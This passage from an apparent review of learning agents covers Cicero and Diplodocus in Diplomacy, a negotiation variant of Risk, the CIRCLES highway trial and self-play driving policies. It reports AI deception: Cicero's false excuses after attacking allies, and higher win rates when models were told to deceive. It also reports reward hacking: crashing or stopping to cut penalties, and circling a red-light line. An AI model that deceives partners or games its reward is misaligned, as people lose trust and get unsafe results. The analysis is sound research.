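The two versions of Diplodocus differ in how strongly the anchor constrained them during training. The ranks come from Elo ratings, which also account for the strength of the opponents and the power each player was assigned. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. DORA's score is close to an equal share, so it was roughly an average player in this group, although the same method had beaten top players in the two-player version.

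Three experts then reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. They thought DORA picked fights it could not win and misjudged how people would respond. One wrote that DORA did not seem to account for vindictiveness, where people may retaliate even when another move would serve them better. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another called it very weak.

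The tournament kept everyone anonymous because the other six players might otherwise have ganged up on the program. But anonymity also removed the effect of reputation, as it did in AlphaStar's test. Reputation matters more in Diplomacy than in StarCraft because people who play together regularly remember who betrayed them. One of the experts found Diplodocus-Low's reasons for changing alliances predictable and "potentially exploitable".

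In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Meta's Diplomacy agents, describes playing against Diplodocus. In one game it invaded his territory early on, then appeared to make peace by building fleets that did not threaten him and supporting his units when they did not need it. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, it attacked at once. Zijlstra also learned from the agent to retreat to easily defended regions instead of protecting his home centres, which he says helped him match its results for a long time in one tournament.

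### Cicero in an online league

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) extended this method to the full game with an agent called Cicero. It combines a planner like Diplodocus's with a language model trained on 12.9 million messages from about 40,000 online games. The planner's human model $\tau$ now uses the conversation as well as the board. If England agrees to withdraw a fleet, the human model assigns the withdrawal a higher probability, but the planner still checks whether England would gain by attacking instead.

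The planner chooses Cicero's orders for the turn. It also chooses orders for the other player that would help Cicero and that the player might accept. The language model then writes a message that fits both sets of orders. The planner chooses both sets again every time Cicero sends or receives a message.

Several filters check each message before it goes out:

- Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense. In a test on 362 examples, they caught 83% of it.
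- Another filter blocks messages that contradict the planned orders. It caught 65% of them in a test and removed 24% of all messages.
- A third estimates how the recipient would react and blocks messages that would hurt Cicero's position, such as one that warns a victim of an attack.

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The comparison with its opponents slightly overstates Cicero's advantage, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100% and every point Cicero won lowered the average of the other six. Cicero scored 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%, which is still a very good result over 40 games.

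The website tells its users that it takes part in AI research, but nobody told these players that a program was in their games. None of their messages during play suggested that they knew, though one person mentioned a suspicion after a game. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the short turns helped hide Cicero's mistakes, and they expect slower games with more detailed negotiation to be harder for Cicero.

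### How much of the score came from talking

A strong planner might win regardless of what messages it sends, and the league results cannot rule this out. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this, first by having the released version of Cicero play 180 games against copies of itself. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. The best setting added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

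This is good evidence that Cicero doesn't need to talk to copies of itself, but weaker evidence that it doesn't need to talk to people. The copies share a planner and can probably predict one another without talking, whereas a person who gets a random reply may look for another ally. The interval also includes a useful effect, since 0.9 centres is almost a fifth of what the average player holds.

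The no-press results also suggest that Cicero's score did not require exceptional negotiation. Diplodocus averaged 26–27% against people who could not talk, and Cicero averaged 25.8% against people who could, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the opponents were different. Cicero probably did need to negotiate competently, because six people who can talk to one another can easily unite against a player who makes no sense.

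Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with people who knew they would face a program. Cicero won 20 of the games, but copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good.

Before each round of talks, people entered the moves they were planning. The researchers counted a suggestion as successful if the player then made the suggested move and had not already planned it. People's suggestions to other people succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero's suggestions to people. Cicero's messages may have been less convincing, but players may also have distrusted it because they suspected it was a program. By the end of a game, they were good at telling which players were Cicero. The league players had not been warned that they might be playing a program, so Cicero may have been more persuasive there.

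The Cicero paper offers little evidence of persuasion. Its example of Cicero changing another player's mind comes from a test game against one of the paper's authors. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considered messages only in terms of the current turn's moves and ignored how they might affect a relationship over the whole game.

### How honest Cicero was

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The design supports this in a narrow sense, since messages are supposed to match the orders Cicero plans at that moment. But Cicero can change its plan after sending a message, and the filters miss some contradictions.

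In the games with people, Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program to find broken promises. It flagged 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to one another. Only about half of the flagged messages were actually broken promises, so the comparison is rough. Players, however, marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people, although they were poor at spotting lies in general. They also lied more to Cicero, in roughly 5% of their messages to it and 2% of their messages to people.

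Zijlstra describes a kind of dishonesty that a count of broken promises would miss. When Cicero planned to attack an ally, every honest message would have revealed the plan, so the filter blocked them all and Cicero went silent. On the next turn it often apologised, saying it had not seen the ally's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. The excuse was false, but people often make it after a silence, and the language model had learned from people. According to Zijlstra, players often accepted it and kept cooperating, unless Cicero used it on them repeatedly. He gives no figures for how often this happened. He also says Cicero's messages were kept truthful for strategic reasons, because players who lie tend to lose the trust of others.

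### Newer language models

The agents in these studies are now several years old, and more recent work on language models in Diplomacy has mostly not included games with people. *DipLLM* (2025) tests a language model in the no-press game against six copies of another program. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) evaluates 16 language models in the full game. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) includes a human result, but for a single-player version. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares how people and models negotiate, which does not require them to play each other. There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of a newer language-model agent in Diplomacy games with people.

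*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test, which used a simpler game than Diplomacy. It adapts Risk so that four players with secret goals can negotiate in private and break their agreements. Forty students and faculty members from the researchers' university played 82 games, each against three language models, and people won 41.5% of them. From the same starting positions, a mixed group of models won 22.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest, won 44.6%, about the same as people.

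People bargained harder than the models, accepting 56% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 80% for Gemini. People promised military support in about one deal in sixteen, while the mixed group promised it in more than one in three. People kept 65% of their agreements, and Gemini kept 78%. An agent that trains only with other models would therefore practice with partners that are more generous than people and, in Gemini's case, more reliable.

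A model's win rate in this game fell from 22.2% to 12.3% when it could not negotiate, though O'Neill and colleagues had designed the game to depend less on planning than Diplomacy does. Telling a model to deceive when useful raised its win rate to 32.7%. But the researchers measured both effects in games between models, and people might be quicker to punish a partner who had deceived them.

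## One hundred cars smoothing traffic on a Tennessee highway

An automated car in rush-hour traffic affects the drivers behind it. Unlike the six people who choose to play Diplomacy with an agent, these drivers have not agreed to take part and may never notice the car. From 14 to 18 November 2022, a research consortium called CIRCLES sent up to 100 partly automated cars into the morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to test whether a few cars driving steadily could save fuel for everyone on the road. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the policy that most of these cars used. The policy controlled only their speed and learned entirely in simulation.

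### How a tap on the brakes becomes a jam

In dense traffic, when one driver slows down slightly, the driver behind reacts a moment late, gets too close, and brakes a little harder. If this continues from car to car, the slowdown grows as it travels backwards, until cars far behind stop completely, even without an accident or roadworks. These stop-and-go waves waste fuel because cars keep braking and accelerating.

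Suppose each driver's dip in speed is $g$ times as deep as that of the car ahead. After $n$ drivers, a dip of $A_0$ has become

$$A_n=A_0\,g^n.$$

If each driver amplified a dip in speed by 5% ($g=1.05$, an invented figure), a dip of 1 metre per second would grow to 3.2 after 24 drivers and about 11 after 49. A controlled car can undo this growth by passing on only part of the dip. For the wave to shrink, each controlled car has to pass on less than 31% of the dip if one car in 25 is controlled, or less than 9% if one in 50 is.

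To damp a wave, a car has to keep a large gap or slow down early. If the car ahead drops from 20 to 15 metres per second for ten seconds, a follower who holds a steady 20 closes the gap between them by 50 metres.

*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea with 22 cars on a circular track. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a stable wave formed after about 90 seconds, making every car speed up and brake periodically. The experimenters then switched one car to FollowerStopper, a hand-written rule that holds a chosen speed and slows only when the gap to the car ahead becomes too small. This reduced speed variance by 50% to 80% and fuel consumption by 20% to 40%.

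The ring was a favourable setting because nobody could overtake the controlled car or fill the gap in front of it, and every wave eventually came back to it. The experimenters could also compare the same drivers on the same track before and after they switched the controller on.

### A simulator with one lane

Jang and colleagues built a single-lane simulator because a simulation of the full highway would have needed careful calibration and run slowly, with hundreds or thousands of vehicles to track. The lead car repeats the speeds recorded in a car that a person drove on Interstate 24. The agent follows the lead car, and 24 simulated human drivers follow behind the agent.

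These drivers obey the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how people follow the car ahead. It sets a driver's acceleration to

$$\dot v=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+\max\left(0,\;vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right).$$

Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $v_0$ is the speed they would choose on an empty road, and $s$ is the gap to the car ahead. The desired gap $s^*$ is the sum of a minimum distance $s_0$, a following time $T$ multiplied by the speed, and an extra margin that grows with $\Delta v$, the speed at which the driver is approaching the car ahead. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the driver's usual acceleration and comfortable braking, and $\delta$ controls how acceleration decreases as the driver's speed nears $v_0$.

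With the illustrative values $v_0=35$ metres per second, $T=1$ second, $s_0=2$ metres, $a=1$, $b=2$ and $\delta=4$, a driver at a steady 20 metres per second keeps a gap of about 23 metres. If the car ahead suddenly slows by 2 metres per second, the desired gap jumps from 22 to 36 metres, and the driver brakes at about 1.5 metres per second squared.

In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) chose the constants so that waves grow at speeds below 18 metres per second. They trained an earlier version of the controller on only four recorded trips, and chose trips with waves because smooth trips give the agent nothing to correct.

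The car at the front replays a recorded drive, so it cannot react to the agent. This method, called log replay, would be a serious flaw if the recorded car drove behind or beside the agent, but it does little harm in front because drivers respond mainly to what is ahead of them. However, the agent's score depends mostly on the 24 drivers behind it, who are human proxies.

Lane changes were the most important behaviour missing from the simulator. During training, no other car could overtake the agent or move into the gap it had opened. On a real highway, a driver in the next lane may move into a 50-metre gap. The controlled car then has to drop back to restore its gap, which slows everyone behind it.

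Lichtlé and colleagues added lane changes to some of their tests, but not to the training. At every step, another car could cut in with a probability that depended on the gap and the speed of the car ahead, and the car ahead could leave the lane. They fitted both probabilities to data from Interstate 24 and found that the earlier controller still smoothed traffic. But cars in this model always cut in at a safe distance, and the probabilities don't change as drivers get used to the controlled cars. Commuters might learn to look for the gaps in front of those cars, much as the staff in the hospital lobby learned that the robot would stop.

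### Five controllers and the shortcuts they found

The team went through five versions of the controller. Each result in this table comes from simulation.

| Version | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalties for the agent's own fuel use and for acceleration | Crashes and very large gaps |
| 2 | A point for every time step and a penalty for gaps outside a permitted range | More crashes and large gaps; fuel economy mostly worse |
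| 3 | Fuel use of the 24 cars behind also counts; the agent sees past speeds of the car ahead and trains over a longer period | No crashes; 20% more miles per gallon for the whole group; gap always at the permitted maximum |
| 4 | A small penalty for large gaps; a recommended speed from a server | Reasonable gaps; 23% more miles per gallon |
| 5 | Control through the car's own cruise control | Reasonable gaps; 23% more miles per gallon |

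Under version 1, the agent could only lose points, so crashing was a way to stop losing them. If it loses 0.3 points per second of driving, it loses 15 points in a full run of 50 seconds, but only 1.5 in a run that ends in a crash after 5 seconds. Version 2 rewarded survival with a point per time step, but the crashes continued.

Stopping is another shortcut, since a parked car uses very little fuel. To prevent it, the team added an override that forced the car to accelerate when the gap to the car ahead exceeded 120 metres or six seconds of driving, whichever was longer. A second override made it brake when it got too close. The permitted range in the reward lay between these two limits, so that the agent would not rely on the overrides.

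Some agents trained with version 2 reduced their own fuel use but did not help the group. Version 3 corrected this by also counting the fuel used by the cars behind. The team changed what the agent observed and the training horizon at the same time, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from the new reward. Agents trained with version 3 found another shortcut by staying at the largest gap the override allowed, so version 4 added a small penalty for every metre of gap.

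The recommended speed in version 4 came from the Speed Planner, a program on a central server. It smoothed live data on average traffic speeds to estimate how fast a car should drive to damp the waves ahead. The data covered stretches of about half a mile and arrived about three minutes late, so a car that only followed the recommended speed would not reliably smooth traffic or keep a sensible gap.

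Versions 1 to 4 set the car's acceleration directly, which was possible on only a few cars. Version 5 instead adjusted the cars' built-in adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows down for the car ahead. The policy chose the maximum speed and one of three following distances (roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds). It no longer received the speed of the car ahead or the distance to it, only a signal that a car was within about 80 metres. But the team could install it on nearly 100 cars and rely on the manufacturer's safety functions.

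The final reward at each time step was

$$r_t=1-c_1a_t^2-c_2\,(v_t-u_t)^2-c_3\bar E_t-c_4I_t,$$

where the constants $c_1$ to $c_4$ set the weight of each penalty:

- The 1 is the point for each time step, which makes it costly to end a run early.
- The term with $a_t^2$ penalises acceleration and braking. Squaring makes one hard stop cost more than several gentle ones.
- The term with $v_t-u_t$ penalises driving faster or slower than $u_t$, the speed that the Speed Planner recommends.
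- $\bar E_t$ is the average fuel use of the agent and the cars behind it.
- $I_t$ is 1 when the gap is so small or so large that an override takes over, and 0 otherwise, so the last term is a fixed penalty. The simulator knows the gap even though the policy does not, so the penalty can still guide training.

In a realistic model of a single car, fuel use jumps when the gears shift, so an agent could save fuel by varying its speed around those jumps. That shortcut would be useless in traffic made up of many different cars. The team therefore smoothed the fuel model so that steady driving generally used the least fuel.

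### Results in simulation

Jang and colleagues tested the deployed controller in three kinds of simulated traffic, with one in 25 cars controlled. The percentages below are changes from the same traffic with no controlled cars, and come from tests with the first of two versions of the Speed Planner.

| Traffic | Miles per gallon | Vehicles getting through | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-go wave | 37.9 → 46.0 (+21%) | +2% | −2% |
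| Bottleneck | 33.6 → 34.6 (+3%) | +15% | +9% |
| Free flow | 36.9 → 36.8 (no change) | +2% | +0.3% |

A 21% rise in miles per gallon means using 17.5% less fuel for the same distance. The rise in the wave case was 30% with the other version of the Speed Planner, so the learned policy was only partly responsible for the result. The researchers ran each test behind very few recorded trips, and the gain depended on the recording. The gain was 9% in another congested case, based on real data from Interstate 24.

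The deployed controller consists of two networks, one for speeds below 60 miles per hour and one for higher speeds. In free flow, the low-speed network would have raised miles per gallon by 34%, but by slowing traffic by more than a quarter. The high-speed network avoids this slowdown but gives up the fuel saving.

The best hand-written controller in the same comparison raised miles per gallon by 18% in the wave case, and another did slightly better than the learned controller in the bottleneck. So reinforcement learning had only a small advantage here, even before the controllers were tested in real traffic.

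### Five mornings on the road

The team recruited drivers from the public. Of 702 people who responded, 170 attended a training session, and about 100 drove at any one time. They drove loops of roughly seven miles in each direction, and the learned controller was active only westbound, where morning congestion builds up.

Before the main test, the team tried four cars with an earlier learned controller on the same highway. They replayed those cars' trips in the simulator and found only a small sim-to-real gap. This is good evidence that the simulated car resembled the real one, but weaker evidence that the 24 simulated drivers resembled the people driving behind it.

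Test drives revealed problems that the simulator had not included. The software treated a car as westbound if its latitude was increasing. In a traffic jam, small errors in the satellite position could make a stationary car seem to move backwards, which switched the controller off. Drivers also complained about uncomfortable changes in speed, so the team limited how far each commanded speed could differ from the car's recent average.

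More problems appeared during the week itself.

| Day | Main fleet | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | More than 80 Nissans on ordinary cruise control | Faults in five trial cars with the learned controller |
| Tuesday | None, because of bad weather | None listed |
| Wednesday | More than 80 Nissans with the learned controller | Speed Planner offline for about ten minutes; some eastbound stretches treated as westbound |
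| Thursday | More than 80 Nissans with the learned controller | Speed Planner slow or not responding |
| Friday | 100 Nissans with the learned controller | None listed |

The full system ran as planned only on Friday. Jang and colleagues list 100 Nissan Rogues for that day, whereas Berkeley News' *Massive Traffic Experiment Pits Machine Learning Against ‘Phantom’ Jams* (2022) describes 100 cars that also included Toyotas and Cadillacs. The Toyotas ran a different controller. According to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025), the team had tried most combinations of planner, controller and sensing leading up to the test. Any effect on traffic would therefore have to be credited to the whole system, including the Speed Planner, and not to the learned policy alone.

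Controlled cars were also scarcer than in the simulations. The project's report to the US Department of Energy, *CIRCLES*, puts their local share at "upwards of 2%", compared with 4% in simulation. In the earlier example, where waves grow by 5% with each driver, going from one controlled car in 25 to one in 50 means each must damp waves more than three times as strongly.

### What the cameras recorded

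The test took place on an unusually well-measured stretch of highway. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025), which concerns a different learned controller on the same interstate, describes 276 cameras on tall poles along 4.2 miles of road. Software turns their video into records of each vehicle's movements. It produced about 600,000 records every morning, but they averaged only 18 seconds and 311 metres because the software often lost track of a vehicle and started a new record. The data therefore rarely show how much fuel a vehicle used over the whole stretch.

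The fuel figures are also estimates. Software sorted the vehicles into six classes, and a formula for each class converted speed, acceleration and road slope into fuel use. In *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data*, Carpio, Almatrudi and colleagues (2025) write that the project's evaluation depends heavily on these formulas, which the team had previously checked only against more detailed simulations. They ran a Toyota RAV4 on rollers in a laboratory and concluded that a formula could give reliable estimates if engineers first tuned the detailed simulation behind it to the real car. This supports the method, but they tested only one model of car, and the highway carried everything from small cars to trucks.

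Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know what the traffic would have been like without the controlled cars. They considered comparisons between days unreliable because traffic varies too much. For their main analysis, they used data from 7 to 9 a.m. on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, and grouped vehicles in 50-metre steps by their distance from the nearest active controlled car ahead. Vehicles close behind a controlled car drove more slowly, varied less in speed and used less fuel at any given moment than vehicles farther back.

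They also looked at slower traffic, below 23 metres per second, during one hour on Friday. To measure how widely the vehicles' speeds and accelerations were scattered, they calculated the determinant of the covariance matrix. It was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. The area the data cover on a plot of speed against acceleration is proportional to the square root of the determinant, so it was about 16% smaller for the closer vehicles.

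These patterns are consistent with the controlled cars smoothing traffic, but there are other possible explanations. Controlled cars are closer together in dense traffic. If one car in 50 is controlled, the average distance between controlled cars in a lane is 1 kilometre when there are 50 cars per kilometre, and 3.3 kilometres when there are 15. Vehicles close behind a controlled car are therefore more often in dense, slow traffic, even if the controlled cars have no effect. Looking only at slower traffic removes part of this problem.

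Impatient drivers may also overtake a slow car, so that the drivers still behind it are those who drive smoothly anyway. The cameras covered all lanes, so researchers could count how often people overtook the controlled cars or cut in front of them. Jang and colleagues report no such count, although cut-ins were the main human behaviour missing from training.

The fuel result is also hard to interpret because it measures fuel per second, and slower cars cover less distance each second. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car far from any controlled car drives at 20 metres per second and burns 1 gram of fuel per second, or 50 grams per kilometre. A car close behind a controlled one drives at 18 metres per second and burns 0.92 grams per second, which is 8% less. But it burns 51 grams per kilometre, which is slightly more. A fuel saving would matter to commuters only if it appeared per kilometre.

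### The missing control group

Jang and colleagues compare some days despite their doubts about doing so. On Friday, speeds varied less than on Monday or Tuesday, and the separate clusters of slow and fast vehicles seen on Tuesday were much less distinct. Neither earlier day is a good baseline. Tuesday had bad weather, and although the paper describes it as a day without automated cars, its schedule lists eight trial cars. On Monday, more than 80 cars were using ordinary cruise control. Carpio and colleagues cite research showing that such systems do not damp waves by themselves, and some may make them worse.

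Even perfect weather would have left only one clean day with the full system. The number of days needed in each group to detect an effect of size $d$ is roughly

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation from day to day, and the two constants give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If average fuel use varied by 8% from one morning to the next, an invented figure, a saving of 5% would take about 40 mornings with the controllers on and 40 with them off. The project's goal of at least 10% would take about 10 of each.

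Loon had an easier task because it could fly a second balloon nearby under its old controller, and the two balloons did not affect each other's wind. On a highway, ordinary cars on the same stretch are a poor comparison group because the controlled cars are supposed to influence them. A better design would switch the controllers on and off in randomly chosen blocks of time on many mornings, and ignore data from the first minutes of each block while waves from the previous one cleared. The equipped cars would stay in traffic either way, so the only planned difference would be whether their controllers were on.

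Researchers could also use the existing data to repeat the distance analysis for Monday, when most of the same fleet used ordinary cruise control. If vehicles close behind those cars also drove more smoothly than vehicles farther back, the pattern on the later days would probably have little to do with the learned policy.

Early publicity made stronger claims than the later analysis. A few days after the test, Berkeley News asked whether a few such cars could ease traffic jams and save fuel, and reported that the answer "seems to be yes". Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* said that one car could influence up to 20 others, but added that the consortium would need months to analyse the data. In 2024, Jang and colleagues still called their findings preliminary and wrote that further analysis might change them.

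Some popular accounts credit the test with fuel savings of 15% to 20%. The summary of the report to the Department of Energy gives no measured saving, and Jang and colleagues give no percentage for the highway. Their simulations did produce savings in that range, such as 17.5% for the stop-and-go wave. Lichtlé and colleagues also report savings of more than 15% on recordings with many waves, but for a controller that set acceleration directly and was not the one deployed. The popular figure comes without a stated method or comparison, so it is best treated as unconfirmed.

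CIRCLES's *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* lists getting more vehicles through bottlenecks as a second aim of the test. In simulation, this was the controller's largest benefit in bottleneck traffic, and it is easier to measure than fuel use because cameras can count vehicles. Jang and colleagues publish no such count for the road. It would need the same on-and-off comparison, run long enough for commuters to get used to the gaps. The learned controller was active in the main fleet on only three mornings, which gave commuters little time to adjust.

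## Driving policies trained against copies of themselves

The automated cars on Interstate 24 controlled only their speed, while a person steered. A car that drives itself through a city also has to merge, turn across oncoming traffic and work out with other drivers who goes first. Drivers share the goal of avoiding a crash, just as both cooks in Overcooked share the goal of making soup, but each driver has a separate destination and would prefer that others wait.

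When two cars meet at a narrow gap between parked vehicles, either can go first, as long as both drivers expect the same one to. People settle this with traffic rules, local habits and signals such as slowing down early. Agents that learn by self-play may settle it with a convention that only their copies share, as the Overcooked agents did. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

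Engineers have tried to prevent such habits by adding reward terms and varying the simulated traffic, or by keeping the policy close to recorded human driving.

### Gigaflow's trillion steps

At Apple, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, on eight graphics processors. A full training run takes under ten days and covers a trillion steps, equivalent to 1.6 billion kilometres or about 9,500 years of driving. Most of that driving is uneventful, so the team discarded the roughly 80% of samples from which the network had least to learn, which more than doubled the training speed.

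One small network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. It receives a list of numbers describing its own vehicle, the nearby lanes and road edges, the traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of the nearest road users. The reward has nine terms, and the simulator draws most of their weights at random for each agent.

| Reward term | Effect | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 point for each waypoint and for the destination | Fixed |
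| Collision | Subtracts the weight, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | Subtracts the weight | 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | Penalises sharp acceleration, braking and turning | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane | Favours the lane's direction and centre | Varies up to a hundredfold |
| Speed | Small reward for moving along the lane | Fixed |
| Reversing | Penalises driving backwards | Varies thirtyfold |
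| Stop line | Penalises crossing at a red light | 0 to 1 |
| Time | Tiny penalty for each step in motion | Fixed |

An agent with a collision weight of 0 loses 1 point for a crash at 10 metres per second, the same amount it gains for one waypoint. An agent with a weight of 3 loses 4 points for the same crash. Each agent knows its own weights but not anyone else's, so it has to cope with cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights and a few who drive against the traffic. Yu and colleagues used private rewards for the same purpose in Overcooked. Gigaflow also varies the size and responsiveness of the vehicles. Up to 5% of agents sometimes cannot see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

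Some design choices compensate for the learning method. Because training discounts distant rewards, long red lights would teach agents to run them. The team therefore kept every simulated red light to ten seconds or less and switched off the time penalty for stationary cars. Cornelisse and colleagues consider this kind of tuning laborious and brittle, because nobody knows in advance which reward will produce human-like driving.

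Gigaflow's finished policy beat specialised programs on three public benchmarks without training on any of them, although its eight training maps came from one of the three, CARLA. Its driving was only moderately human-like. It scored 0.62 on a scale that measures how closely simulated traffic matches recordings, compared with 0.72 for the recordings themselves and 0.50 for a policy that makes every road user stand still.

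### What 3 million kilometres without an incident means

In a long simulated test, Gigaflow's cars averaged over 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before colliding or leaving the road. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The simulated test is stricter than police records because it counts even slight contacts, but its traffic was much easier to deal with.

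Every other driver in this test was a copy of the policy with cautious settings, so the self-play score is weak evidence of how the policy would do among other kinds of drivers. The team also removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion, restored ordinary traffic lights, added a 10-centimetre margin to the vehicle sizes that agents perceived, and let agents make 15 decisions per second instead of about three.

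The Waymax benchmark tests the policy among cars that drive differently from those it trained with. Each eight-second scene starts from recorded traffic, and simple rules control the other cars. Gigaflow had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, or one for every half hour of driving. The team reviewed all of them and blamed 56% on the benchmark's cars, for example when they swerved into Gigaflow's car. In another 42%, the car was already touching something when the scene began. That left five collisions that the policy caused and could have avoided, or one every 20 hours. Five events are too few for a reliable rate, and the team was judging its own system. Still, the difference between 20 hours and 17.5 years shows how much the figure depends on the other drivers and on the accuracy of the car's information.

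### An attempt to build the same for Tartu

In August 2026, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen of the University of Tartu in Estonia described a similar system for their own city in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained their policies in a free simulator called PufferDrive, on a detailed map with 436 kilometres of Tartu's lanes, and modelled the rewards on Gigaflow's. Their networks had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's. The one they studied most closely, a transformer, trained on 57 years of simulated driving.

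Domain randomisation addressed the physical part of the sim-to-real gap. Each car had its own road grip and response to steering and acceleration, and the policy could not observe these settings. Policies trained without the variation in steering and acceleration response steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

On one set of CARLA routes, the transformer scored 29 out of 100, compared with Gigaflow's 93. It collided with other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow. It lost points mainly by breaking traffic rules, and it also took wrong turns and got stuck.

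In some of the red-light violations, the policy exploited the reward. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and the policy loses points for crossing it on red. The policy sometimes avoided this penalty by moving into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line. The researchers attribute about 16% of the 110 violations they watched to this trick. Most of the others occurred because the two simulators define running a red light differently.

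The clearest case of a private convention came from a test of who gives way. The team set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a yield line. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the yield lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one encounter, so the copies seem to avoid each other without using the lines. A person on the main road would expect the other car to wait, and might not brake in time if it didn't.

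The policy was also inconsistent at pedestrian crossings, where it stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at the kerb. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it usually passed behind them, but in 15% of cases it drove in front of them. It nearly always turned from the correct lane, but it changed lanes only one to three seconds before left turns, which would give drivers behind it little warning.

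Sisask and colleagues think their policies also rely too much on cooperation. When a policy tried to overtake and met an oncoming car in CARLA, both cars braked, and then neither moved. Training data also support this view. Drivers with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about a fifth of driver pairs included such a driver. If one driver in a pair was careless, the other's caution made little difference.

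The researchers suggest longer training, larger networks and more explicit guidance on traffic law. More training may help with red lights, since Gigaflow used a similar penalty and hardly ever ran a red light. It is less likely to teach the policy who has priority at a yield line, because training does not push copies to change if they never collide. The researchers could not find a general definition of yielding to use in the reward, so they suggest learning it from human driving instead.

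### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues had tried this two months earlier. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains nine-second traffic scenes recorded by the driverless taxi company Waymo. They took 200 scenes, 30 minutes in total, and copied only the movements of Waymo's own car, which an expert was driving by hand. They used behavioural cloning on these movements to train the anchor, a network that predicts what the expert would do.

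They then trained a new policy by self-play. It earned 1 point for reaching its destination, lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and was penalized for departing from the anchor's predictions. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the Diplomacy agents, but in the opposite direction, so it is largest when the policy rarely does something that people often do. Training ran for 20 billion 0.1-second steps, about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

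For the main test, the team ran the policy in 10,000 new scenes with log replay, in which other road users repeat their recorded movements. A collision counts as at-fault if the other vehicle is in front and the policy's car is moving towards it. The score in this table is the share of trips that reach the destination without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving used | Method | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Score |
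|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Self-play | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | Anchored self-play | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | Anchored self-play | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 30 hours | Anchored self-play | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days | Imitation (SMART) | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and 30 hours did no better. SMART, a leading imitation model, was trained on the full dataset and still caused more than twice as many. Its low score, however, came mainly from failing to reach the destination rather than from collisions.

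The collisions also became less severe. Serious injuries become much more likely when a collision changes the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Without an anchor, 23% of at-fault collisions exceeded that threshold, compared with 2% with the anchor. The number of these severe collisions fell from about 50 to about one per 10,000 scenes.

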